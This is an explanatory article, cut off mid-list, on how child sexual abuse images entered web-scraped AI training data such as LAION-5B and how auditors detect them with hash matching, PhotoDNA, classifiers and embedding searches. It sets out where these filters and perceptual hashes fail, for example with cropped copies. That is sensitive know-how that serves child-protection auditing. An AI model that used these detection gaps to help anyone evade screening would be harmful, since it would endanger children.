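# Child sexual abuse images in AI training data: how they are found and whether contaminated models can be repaired

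## What is in a web-scraped image dataset, and which images in it are illegal?

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. Developers train them on captioned pictures, often billions, which software collects automatically from the public web. The web also contains photographs and videos of child sexual abuse, and some of these have ended up in the training data. This became widely known in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators.

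Child-protection bodies call such images child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. A training dataset is contaminated if it contains illegal images, as is a model that has trained on them. Contamination is hard to deal with partly because the law forbids nearly everyone to look at the images, so finding them requires indirect methods. Deleting them from the dataset also does not change a model that has already trained on them.

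### Links, captions and missing pictures

A dataset like LAION-5B is made up of image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture, or a link to one, and its caption from the web. The caption usually comes from the alt text, a line that the maker of a web page can attach to a picture for screen-reading software to read aloud to blind visitors. Under 40% of web images have alt text, and shop owners often write theirs to rank well in search engines, according to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*, a visual essay on how LAION-5B was made. A caption is therefore a poor guide to what a picture shows.

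LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced it, reports 5.85 billion image-text pairs: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. Each record holds an identifying number, the picture's web address, caption, height and width, and a few scores. One score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely the picture is to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. LAION produced it with its own classifier, a model that sorts images into categories.

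The dataset does not include the pictures themselves. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation downloaded the pictures to compute the scores and then discarded them, and anyone who wants to use the dataset must fetch them again from the original sites. Copyright is one reason for this arrangement. The arrangement also matters for contamination, because each laboratory that downloaded the pictures from LAION's list of addresses came into possession of whatever the addresses led to.

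Laboratories that use the same dataset may also hold different pictures. David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the addresses his team checked were already dead. A company that downloaded the pictures in 2022 may have trained on abuse images that later auditors cannot find. LAION can correct its own list but not the copies that other people made.

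The collection is too large for anyone to have looked through all of it. Buschek and Thorp calculated that viewing each image for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would take one person 781 years. Schuhmann and colleagues instead used software to classify the images, and it flagged about 3% of them, or some 175 million, as "not safe for work". They tagged these images and left them in so that users could decide for themselves, and they strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. By then the developers of Stable Diffusion had trained a public model on parts of it.

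### How a model learns from the pairs

Stable Diffusion belongs to a family called diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. It has three parts, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, describe it. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. An autoencoder squeezes a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and can expand such a grid back into a picture. Between them sits a denoising network, which does most of the learning. One step of training goes like this:

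1. The training program takes an image-text pair, encodes the caption as $c$ and compresses the picture to a grid $z_0$.
2. It picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into the grid, so that $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure static).
3. The network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and outputs a guess at the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$.
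4. The program measures the error, $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$, and adjusts the network slightly to make it smaller.

After many millions of such steps, the network can estimate what to remove from a noisy picture to bring it closer to its caption. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt, which is the user's written description. The network estimates the noise and the program subtracts part of it. This repeats, typically a few dozen times, and then the autoencoder expands the result into a finished picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

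The adjustable numbers inside the network are its weights, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together. The early Stable Diffusion models have about a billion. During training, each picture changes many weights slightly and each weight is changed by many pictures, so the model contains no separate picture files to delete. Removing a link from LAION's list takes a moment, but nobody knows in general which weights to change to remove one picture's influence from a model. Creţu and colleagues note that developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and take the other two parts ready-made. Contamination could therefore in principle also enter through a component that somebody else trained.

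Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in prompts. They can then block a prompt, check an output before the customer sees it, or replace the model. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify on their own machine, so the developer loses all of those controls. LAION (2024), announcing a cleaned version of its dataset, noted that open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral come without their training data, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Thiel's team could audit LAION-5B only because it was public, and he suspects that other developers' undisclosed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees.

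Anyone who has a model's weights can also keep training it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new data, costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. If $W$ is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the method learns two smaller tables, $B$ (1,000 by 8, say) and $A$ (8 by 1,000), and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in $W$. People share these corrections as small files, called LoRA adaptors, separately from the base model. Creţu and colleagues put the usual training time at under an hour on a small graphics processor. Thiel guessed at the end of 2023 that thousands of models descended from one version of Stable Diffusion alone.

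### Which pictures are illegal

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. Many statutes still use the older term "child pornography". Greijer and Doek (2025) advise against this term outside legal texts because "pornography" suggests consenting adults and a legitimate product. They wrote their *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* for a working group of international child-protection and police bodies.

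The exact boundary depends on the country. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* covers a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct if making it involved a real minor, if it is a digital image that an ordinary viewer would take for one of a real minor, or if someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in the conduct. British practice sorts the material by severity into categories A, B and C, and category C includes indecent images that show no sexual activity.

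Most of the 175 million pictures that LAION's classifier flagged are presumably ordinary adult pornography, which is legal in most of Europe and North America but, as Greijer and Doek note, not in most other parts of the world. It differs from CSAM in the age of the person shown, which can be hard to judge from a picture. Trained analysts who checked suspected images for the Stanford team had to leave some unclassified because they could not tell the person's age.

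Sharing intimate images without the subject's consent is a different wrong. When the subject is an adult, the offence is the sharing, and countries have only recently begun to legislate on it. The European Union adopted a directive criminalising it in 2024. Thiel found many such images in LAION-5B and considers them a separate problem, because most of the people in them never wanted them distributed. Consent is irrelevant when the person is under 18. Greijer and Doek write that no child can consent to their own sexual exploitation, so a sexually explicit picture of a minor is CSAM even if the minor took it.

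Ordinary photographs of children, at a birthday party or on a beach, are legal, and a web-scale dataset contains a huge number of them. Nudity alone does not make them illegal. An English appeal court held in 2002 that nakedness in a legitimate setting does not make an image pornographic, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content*. Ordinary photographs do raise privacy concerns. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might expose children's private information, none of them illegal. LAION removed every link that matched, although it could confirm the concern for only some. The law is unsettled on pictures that fall between family photographs and CSAM, in which children are posed and sexualised but there is no explicit activity. The international treaties leave these pictures out of their definitions and many states permit them,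 but some countries, including Norway and South Africa, have broader laws.

Countries' laws differ further on drawn and wholly synthetic images. Several European legal instruments cover "realistic images" of a child who does not exist, but the Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention lets states opt out, and Greijer and Doek count three of its 48 parties that have. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet restates that it is illegal in Britain to make, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM, and a separate British offence covers drawings. Germany punishes generation as well as possession and distribution, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026).

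In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show a minor in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). A year later Congress adopted the present test, which asks whether a digital image is "indistinguishable" from one of a real child. That term excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, though some of these may still fall under a separate section on *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. Because laws differ between countries, the same download from a list of links used in dozens of countries can contain more illegal files in one place than in another. Photographs of the abuse of real children, which were the concern of the LAION-5B audit, are the most clearly illegal.

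### Who may look

A few organisations routinely review this material. The one in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). American internet companies must report apparent CSAM on their systems to its CyberTipline, which has run since 1998. NCMEC staff may review the reports before making them available to the police, and a separate programme helps to identify the children. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that this programme has reviewed more than 425 million images and videos.

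The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) plays a similar role in Canada, and its analysts checked the Stanford team's suspected matches. In Britain, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess every report by hand against the legal categories. Their authority to do so comes from a *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs, which offers protection to people who handle such images in order to combat them.

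All three bodies also keep hash lists, databases of fingerprints of known abuse images, which are probably their most useful resource for anyone cleaning a dataset. A cryptographic hash changes completely if any part of a file changes, while a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known perceptual hashing system. Either kind of hash lets an outsider learn that a file matches a known abuse image without seeing it. In 2024 LAION received about 14 million hashes from C3P and 2.2 million from the IWF.

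A university researcher normally has no such standing. *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, another section of the U.S. Code, applies to "any person" who knowingly receives the material, and that wording makes no exception for good intentions. English courts have held that downloading an indecent image of a child counts as "making" one. Read literally, that made police officers offenders if they copied a suspect's disk, so Parliament created a defence for them in 2003. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, most American institutions, including Thiel's, may not view CSAM even to verify it. His team had PhotoDNA's servers fetch and fingerprint the images at the suspect addresses, and never opened the images itself.

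There is also a non-legal reason, which is that exposure to this material can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists this risk among the things that set the problem apart from other work on harmful content.

### When the discovery comes

A developer's options for dealing with contamination depend heavily on when someone notices it. Before training, the developer can, with little effort, check the links or files against hash lists, drop the matches and report them where the law requires it. This check can miss illegal images because a hash list covers only images that an authorised body has already seen.

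If illegal images are found after training but before release, they have already shaped the model's weights, so cleaning the dataset is not enough. The developer can discard the model and train a new one on cleaned data, which Kale and colleagues call the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Machine unlearning is cheaper. It changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data, though current methods guarantee this only probabilistically. The developer still holds every copy of the model, so it can also decide not to release it.

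After release, a company can still replace a model if its weights are closed, because the model runs on the company's own servers. Open weights will already have spread to private computers and into fine-tuned models, and a recall can't reach every copy. LAION-5B was an example of this worst case, because the Stanford findings came out more than a year after Stable Diffusion. LAION took the dataset offline immediately. About ten days later, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no model withdrawn in response, although he thought most of the harm came from the models.

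## How do abuse images get into training data?

Abuse images reached LAION-5B the same way as its other pictures. Someone posted them on a website, a crawler copied the page, and LAION's software picked up the link along with billions of others. Several organisations handled the link, and most had some chance to keep it out of the dataset.

### From a web page to a list of links

The images start on public web pages. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that known abuse images in LAION-5B came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Children and victims of child sexual abuse are being ‘failed’, warns charity* (2026) reports 310,437 web addresses with this material for 2025. Facebook made more than 21 million reports to NCMEC in 2022, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery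 of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Facebook has since blocked the crawler that LAION relied on from most or all of its pages, so its figure is better evidence of how common the material is on ordinary platforms than of where LAION's links came from.

The website where an image is uploaded has the first chance to stop it, by checking uploads against a list of hashes of known abuse images, but American law doesn't require the website to look for them. LAION called it worrying that about a thousand links to known images could still be live more than a year after it assembled its dataset.

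Next comes Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its crawler can visit only a fraction of the web, so it ranks sites by how easily a reader can reach them through links. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, identifies the measure as harmonic centrality. In its standard form, the score of a site $x$ is

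$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the number of links that lead from site $y$ to site $x$ by the shortest path. A site that many others link to directly scores high, and the crawler takes more pages from it. An abuse image on a popular site is therefore more likely to enter the archive than the same image on an obscure one.

Common Crawl mostly saves the code of web pages and not their pictures, so it has almost no images to compare with a list of image hashes. But it could skip addresses known to host abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a list of pages with confirmed abuse images, which member organisations can use for blocking. Baack found that Common Crawl deliberately curates very little, because some users, such as hate speech researchers, need the material that curation would remove. Its director told him that downstream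 users were responsible for classifying content, and staff intervened manually only against spam.

There is little sign that this has changed. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the crawler works and how site owners can block it, but mentions no check for illegal images. In *Q2 2026 Update*, the director, Skrenta (2026), lists priorities that include better coverage of neglected languages, publishers' control over their content and tools for researchers, but not abuse images. Common Crawl may still screen its crawls without saying so publicly.

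Correcting the archive afterwards is hard. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to *The Atlantic*'s accusation that Common Crawl lied to publishers about its activities, Skrenta (2025) wrote that the organisation can't edit a published file without breaking its integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the unwanted address out of later crawls and hides it in its search tools. Anyone who builds a dataset from the old files, which remain unchanged, can still collect the address. The archive also keeps growing, and the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages.

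LAION's software searched the archive's metadata and extracted the address of every image that had alt text. LAION could have removed addresses known to child-protection bodies at this point, but that would probably have caught very few. When LAION compared its links with the Internet Watch Foundation's hashed addresses in 2024, it found one match. The Foundation's list changes constantly, so a version from 2021 or 2022 might have matched more.

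### What LAION's software checked

LAION then had to download each picture to examine it. For LAION-400M, the smaller dataset released in 2021, volunteers lent their computers. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, thanks friends and relatives who "did not know what they were helping with". Any of the volunteers' computers may have downloaded an illegal file. For LAION-5B, LAION used about 300 small rented cloud machines.

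The software threw out tiny files and very short captions. Then it tested whether caption and picture belonged together, using CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns both pictures and text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents content, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together. If $u$ is the embedding of the picture and $v$ that of the caption, their similarity is

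$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which cut about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. No other filter in the pipeline removed nearly as many. It checked only how well each caption matched its image, so an illegal picture with an accurate caption could pass as easily as a legal one.

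The check for illegal content reused the same embeddings. Schuhmann describes how it worked for LAION-400M:

1. The software compared each picture with a set of category words, some neutral, such as "landscape", and some sexual. If the two closest words were both sexual, it tagged the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work). If only one was, the tag was "UNSURE", and otherwise "UNLIKELY".
2. It dropped any picture tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" whose caption contained words related to children.
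3. It compared the picture with a second set of category words, related to children and teenagers, and dropped it if either of the two closest matches indicated someone under age.

The software removed an abuse image only if both the sexual test and the child test flagged it. If the first step returned "UNLIKELY", the software didn't check the caption.

Schuhmann called the procedure very conservative because it threw away many harmless pictures, but it also missed many sexual ones. His team labelled 3,456 pictures from the finished dataset by hand and found 12 that deserved the "NSFW" tag. The software had tagged only four of them, along with 73 pictures that did not deserve it. Twelve pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but if eight misses in 3,456 were typical, the full 413 million would include nearly a million untagged sexual pictures. Schuhmann thought the overall share low enough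 "to make this not an issue". That is a reasonable view of adult pornography in a research dataset, but a poor one if a handful of the missed pictures show child sexual abuse.

For LAION-5B, the organisation kept a CLIP-based filter for illegal content and trained a better classifier for sexual content in general. The classifier produces $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, the score from 0 to 1 that accompanies each link. In the release announcement, Romain Beaumont (2022) counts a picture as unsafe if it scores above 0.5 and reports 96% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. Beaumont is confident that a generative model trained on the data would not turn out unexpectedly unsafe, but warns that harmful pictures may remain even in the "safe" part.

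LAION's classifier scored how likely pictures were to be unsafe, but the score does not separate adults from children, and LAION left the high-scoring pictures in the dataset. LAION later found that the overwhelming majority of the abuse images it could match had scored above 0.99. That share is high partly because Thiel's team began its search with the pictures the classifier had rated most unsafe. Even so, LAION published links to many abuse images that its own software had marked as almost certainly unsafe.

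### Why the filters failed

Thiel gave Hendrix three reasons: LAION had not consulted a child-safety organisation, some of its keywords made little sense, and it never compared the pictures with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

The keywords are poorly suited to CLIP, which learns to link a word to a look when many web captions pair the two. "Underaged", one of Thiel's examples, is a legal concept that depends on a date of birth, and no particular look goes with it. People who post abuse images don't caption them that way either. Thiel accepts that the keywords removed some material, but he told Fortune (2023) his impression was that AI enthusiasts without much experience of such safety measures had built the dataset.

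Thiel claims that LAION, with expert help, could have run the missing hash check while assembling the dataset and removed every known abuse image. In principle that's right, because the software had access to each picture when it computed the embeddings. But Thiel recalled that Microsoft's PhotoDNA service allows about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking 50 billion candidates would take more than 300 years, so in practice LAION would have needed a far larger allowance or its own hash list. Checking only the 175 million pictures that its classifier flagged, where abuse images were most likely to be found, would have taken about 13 months.

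LAION later had a much easier way to find links to abuse images. In early 2023 it computed a cryptographic hash for every picture in LAION-5B so that nobody could slip altered files into the dataset. In 2024 it compared those hashes with lists of hashes of known abuse images, which let it find the links without opening any of the images. It could have done this a year earlier if it had asked for the lists. Such a check misses unknown images and altered copies, but it would have found many of the links that Stanford reported.

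LAION's account has changed. On the day it withdrew the dataset, LAION (2023) defended its "rigorous filters" and pointed to the steps in the 2021 announcement. Eight months later it conceded that current filters alone can't guarantee protection, and it recommended that anyone who builds a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from expert bodies. It also stressed that few links had slipped through and that its resources were limited. LAION and Thiel now agree on the remedy, but they disagree on whether the failure came from the limits of available technology or from LAION not asking for help. Thiel has the better case that LAION could have asked for help, since PhotoDNA and the hash lists existed well before LAION did.

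### The warnings before 2023

LAION knew of the risk from the start. Schuhmann's 2021 post says the filters exist because nobody could guarantee that Common Crawl's data was free of illegal content. That same year, a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how the organisation handled such material. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that they had tried to remove it but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", 404 Media reported.

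Outsiders found related problems in LAION's data. Abeba Birhane and two co-authors published a critique of LAION-400M in October 2021 that covered pornography among other subjects. Schuhmann and colleagues write that findings of this kind led them to improve the tagging in LAION-5B. Google audited the LAION data behind its first Imagen model and found pornographic images and racist slurs, among other things. It decided in 2022 not to release the model, Fortune (2023) reported.

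A more specific warning came in August 2022, when a user of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets and models, flagged a LAION-5B entry whose text seemed to relate to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later. The link was dead by then, but he removed the entry because of its caption. The AI researcher Alex Champandard, who found this exchange, told 404 Media that the delay was "highly questionable". When he complained publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none.

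Mitchell may well have been right about what people had found, but the law kept most of them from searching properly, so the evidence was captions and anecdotes. Champandard's tip set off the Stanford investigation, but the first sample that Thiel's team sent to PhotoDNA produced no matches.

### The second failure, at the training stage

Developers who downloaded the pictures could choose which ones to train on, and Thiel calls those choices the second lapse. He told Hendrix that the first models trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the pictures LAION had scored as unsafe. Most of the abuse images his team found had unsafe scores above 0.9. The cross-section also included adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and he believes that this combination enabled the models to produce CSAM.

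Leaving out the images with high $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ scores would have removed little of the data. One of the versions that LAION published in 2024 drops everything that scores above 0.45, and loses about 3% of the links. The developers of Stable Diffusion selected their data for other qualities. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, the developers used the English pairs, a high-resolution set and an "aesthetic" set of pictures that a model had rated as attractive.

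Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, disputes the criticism. It told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset and then fine-tuned them to reduce remaining problems, and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. It did not say which pictures the filter had removed. "Filtered" could mean selected for sharpness and beauty or for safety, so the statement doesn't establish whether the filter removed abuse images.

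Developers now report more checks. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) presents companies' own accounts, which Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, collected but did not audit. Google runs hash matching and classifiers over its training data. In 2025 it found abuse images while preparing datasets and reported them to NCMEC before training any model on them. Mistral AI excludes certain websites and removes all nudity. Anthropic, which made no image generators in the period covered, was still setting up hash matching. Google's finds are probably the most revealing, because many of its datasets come from sources that already have child-safety protections.

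### Other ways in

Many developers start from a subset of the original dataset that someone else made, such as a collection of faces or high-resolution pictures. The subset includes any links to abuse images that fall within its selection. If those links are later removed from the original, they stay in the subset until whoever maintains it removes them too. When Stanford's findings came out, LAION took down the derived datasets it knew of and could access.

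Abuse images are harder to remove from collections shared through academic torrents. Researchers use torrents to share collections too large for an ordinary server, with many users' computers passing the files on to one another. These collections can contain the images themselves. When a website deletes an abuse image, the link in LAION's list stops working, but a copy in a torrent remains available for as long as anyone keeps sharing it. There may also be no central host that could scan the collection or withdraw it.

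Data from a business partner or another platform comes with assurances of varying strength. Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, told Portnoff and Simpson that its contracts require the studios to warrant that their footage contains nothing illegal. Its moderators also review every item and have found no CSAM. Reviewing every item is feasible for a film archive but not for billions of pictures. Meta filters its sources for CSAM, except those that people have fully reviewed and those where it has evidence that the platform screens for abuse images. That evidence includes the platform's terms of use and public statements. The exemption for platforms looks like a weak point, because some of the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media.

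Age is also hard to verify in pictures that users upload themselves. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensic scientist at Purdue University, has law-enforcement status for her research and could use pictures that people post of themselves on adult forums. She told 404 Media that she won't collect them, because she can't verify that everyone who posted was over 18. A company that trains on its customers' pictures faces the same uncertainty on a larger scale.

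Some abuse images are added deliberately. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model chooses the training images, so an offender can include abuse images, and filtering the original dataset can't prevent this. The platforms that host the resulting models seldom see the images used to train them. Civitai, one of the largest, told Portnoff and Simpson that it has no training datasets to clean because it doesn't develop its own models.

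## How can a dataset be searched for images that almost no one may look at?

An auditor can't lawfully look through a dataset for abuse images, so software searches it using numbers calculated from each picture (hashes, classifier scores and embeddings). An authorised analyst sees only the few pictures that the software flags. Each method finds some abuse images and misses others, and David Thiel's 2023 audit of LAION-5B used all three.

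### Exact copies of known images

Cryptographic hashes find exact copies. MD5, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 128-bit number. The search has three steps:

1. An authorised body such as C3P computes the hash of each abuse image in its archive and shares the list of hashes without the images.
2. The dataset's owner computes the hash of each picture in the dataset.
3. A program looks for hashes that appear in both lists, and the owner removes and reports the matching entries.

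*Separating fact from fiction* (Sexton, 2026), a defence of these methods by the IWF's technology chief, describes comparing hashes as checking whether a number is in a database. Accidental matches practically never happen. LAION compared 16.2 million hashes with those of its 5.85 billion pictures, about $10^{17}$ comparisons. Two unrelated files share an MD5 hash with a probability of 1 in $2^{128}$, so the chance of any accidental match was about 3 in $10^{22}$.

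A saved hash can also be checked after the image has gone offline. LAION had saved its hashes in 2023, so it could still match links that had stopped working by 2024. It estimates that 1,228 of the 2,236 links it removed were dead. A tool that has to download each image first would have missed those.

When a website resizes or recompresses an upload, it creates a new file with a new hash, so the original's hash no longer matches. By LAION's figures, the C3P and IWF lists produced at most 1,147 matches between them. The other suspect links, at least 1,089, matched only a list of hashes that Thiel supplied after his own audit. With the two official lists alone, LAION would have missed nearly half of the suspect links. Some of those may be legal, since LAION opened none of them, but many are probably altered copies.

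### Altered copies of known images

Perceptual hashes are meant for altered copies. Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together its likely steps from what is public:

1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides this small picture into 36 overlapping squares.
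3. For each square it computes four numbers from 0 to 255, which measure how sharply the brightness rises and falls across and down the square.
4. The resulting 144 numbers are the hash. To compare two hashes $x$ and $y$, the software computes their distance,

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144} (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

and reports a match if the distance is below a chosen threshold.

The software misses altered copies if the threshold is too low and matches unrelated pictures if it is too high. Microsoft doesn't disclose the value it uses. Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on altered copies of 2,000 photographs and recommends a threshold between 150 and 175. In that range it recognised about 99% of the compressed or resized copies and he saw no false matches, but it did much worse on cropped copies. Sexton writes that such tools can recognise cropped images, but on Steinebach's evidence this is true only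 of very slight crops.

A later test of PhotoDNA gave worse results. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, compared every pair in a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched one pair of visibly different pictures and missed 24.1% of the pairs that look the same to a person. At 175, it made 32 false matches and missed 17.8%. These miss rates are far higher than Steinebach's, probably because duplicates that occur naturally in a collection differ in more ways than compression and size.

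The two tests' false-match results differ less than they seem to. A collection of 200,000 pictures contains about 20 billion pairs, so the portraits gave one false match per 20 billion comparisons at the lower threshold and one per 600 million at the higher. Steinebach's larger test compared 600 pictures with 160,000 others, a total of 96 million comparisons, which is too few to expect an error that rare.

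Even such rare errors add up in a large dataset, because the software compares every picture with every hash on the list. At one error per 20 billion comparisons, checking the 175 million pictures that LAION's classifier flagged against a list of one million hashes would give nearly 9,000 false matches, several times the number of links that LAION eventually removed. An audit of a few hundred thousand pictures would give a few dozen at most. These figures are rough because the error rate is based on a single pair of portraits, and front-facing portraits resemble one another more than pictures from all over the web do.

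In 2023 the European Commission gave the European Parliament a much lower false-positive rate for PhotoDNA, at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, but found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. If the figure means errors per comparison, their own result at the stricter threshold is close to it. But the original requirement, which Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, was set in errors per image. By that measure PhotoDNA did far worse, with about 1 picture in 100,000 involved in a false match.

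The dispute is mostly about scanning private messages, where an innocent person can lose their account over a false match. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, answering academics who had warned of millions of errors a day, wrote that the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized" in years of PhotoDNA scanning. False matches matter less to developers cleaning a dataset, who can use a loose threshold because each error removes only one harmless picture out of billions. An auditor who wants to publish a count needs a stricter threshold and a person to confirm each match, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends wherever the stakes are high.

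Neither test used actual abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such images for access, but none had agreed by the time they submitted their paper. PhotoDNA's error rates on the material it was built to detect will remain uncertain until someone with lawful access publishes a test.

### Images that nobody has reported

Auditors use a classifier to find images that are on no hash list. Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier* compares it to a spam filter, which learns from labelled examples to sort messages it hasn't seen before. The examples for a CSAM classifier include confirmed abuse images, so only organisations with lawful access to them can build the classifier. It returns a probability that a new image is CSAM.

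The best-known classifier comes from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. Thorn (2026) reports that in 2025 its classifiers flagged more than 3.84 million files as possible new CSAM on the systems of companies that use its software. These files still need review. Once someone has verified an image, its hash can be added to Thorn's library so that hash matching can find later copies.

A classifier can't search a whole dataset by itself, because abuse images are so rare. Suppose LAION-5B contains 2,000 of them, and a classifier finds every one but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless pictures. The number of false alarms is

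$$5{,}850{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 5{,}850{,}000$$

Only about one in 2,900 flagged pictures would be an abuse image. At ten seconds per picture, reviewing them all would take one analyst about eight years of full-time work. For half of the flagged pictures to be abuse images, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in three million.

Even 0.1% may be optimistic. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, puts the accuracy of machine-learning detection at 70% to 85%. That figure is second-hand and of limited use here, because accuracy combines missed images and false alarms. Creţu and colleagues got a clearer result on an easier task, deciding whether an ordinary picture shows a child at all. They tested automatic methods on a sample of training images, and one that used both the picture and its caption found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of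 those without.

An auditor can reduce false alarms by flagging only the highest-scoring pictures, though this misses more abuse images. Running the classifier on a small group of already suspect pictures also helps. If one in 20 of them is an abuse image, the same 0.1% false-alarm rate gives about 50 real finds for each false alarm.

### Images close to a confirmed one

The embeddings that LAION computed for its caption check offer a way to find such a group, since similar pictures have similar embeddings. A nearest-neighbour search uses them like this:

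1. The auditor takes the embedding of a confirmed abuse image.
2. The software measures its similarity to the embeddings of the other pictures in the dataset.
3. It returns the closest ones, perhaps a hundred, as candidates for further checks.

This search doesn't require anyone to open or download a picture. Thiel compared it to a reverse image search that matches by theme instead of appearance. It can find altered copies that a hash missed, or other pictures of the same victim. 404 Media reports that related images of victims were clustered in the dataset.

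Closeness is weak evidence, however, because legal pictures can also lie near an abuse image. The search depends entirely on the confirmed images it starts from. Thiel told Hendrix that a false match among them, say a photograph of a toaster, would have spoiled the next steps, because its neighbours would have been useless as candidates. The search also misses any abuse image that resembles none of the confirmed ones.

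One part of the audit shows how well the method can work. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, Thiel's team began with 27 PhotoDNA matches in the first segment of the dataset's non-English portion. Searching around these matches gave 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, or one in 22, compared with roughly one suspect link in 2.6 million across the whole dataset. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared as many as eight times.

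### How the Stanford audit combined the methods

Thiel's team worked from about September to December 2023. The obvious plan, sending every link to PhotoDNA, was out of the question. At the service's default rate of five queries a second, 5.85 billion links would take

$$\frac{5{,}850{,}000{,}000}{5} = 1{,}170{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 37 \text{ years}$$

Checking every image would mean downloading the whole dataset, including the illegal pictures. An organisation with legal authority and its own copy of PhotoDNA could do that, but a university team had to choose which links to send. Computing power is not the obstacle. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could download the dataset in a week. The 2008 requirements for PhotoDNA called for at least 500 images a second, and at that speed one machine could hash the dataset in about 135 days.

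Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, nearest-neighbour searches and classifiers. As he explained it to Hendrix, the audit went roughly as follows:

1. The team picked out the links most likely to lead to abuse images, mainly by their $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ scores and in some early samples by keywords.
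2. It sent these links to PhotoDNA's servers, so that it never had to download a picture itself, and recorded the links that matched.
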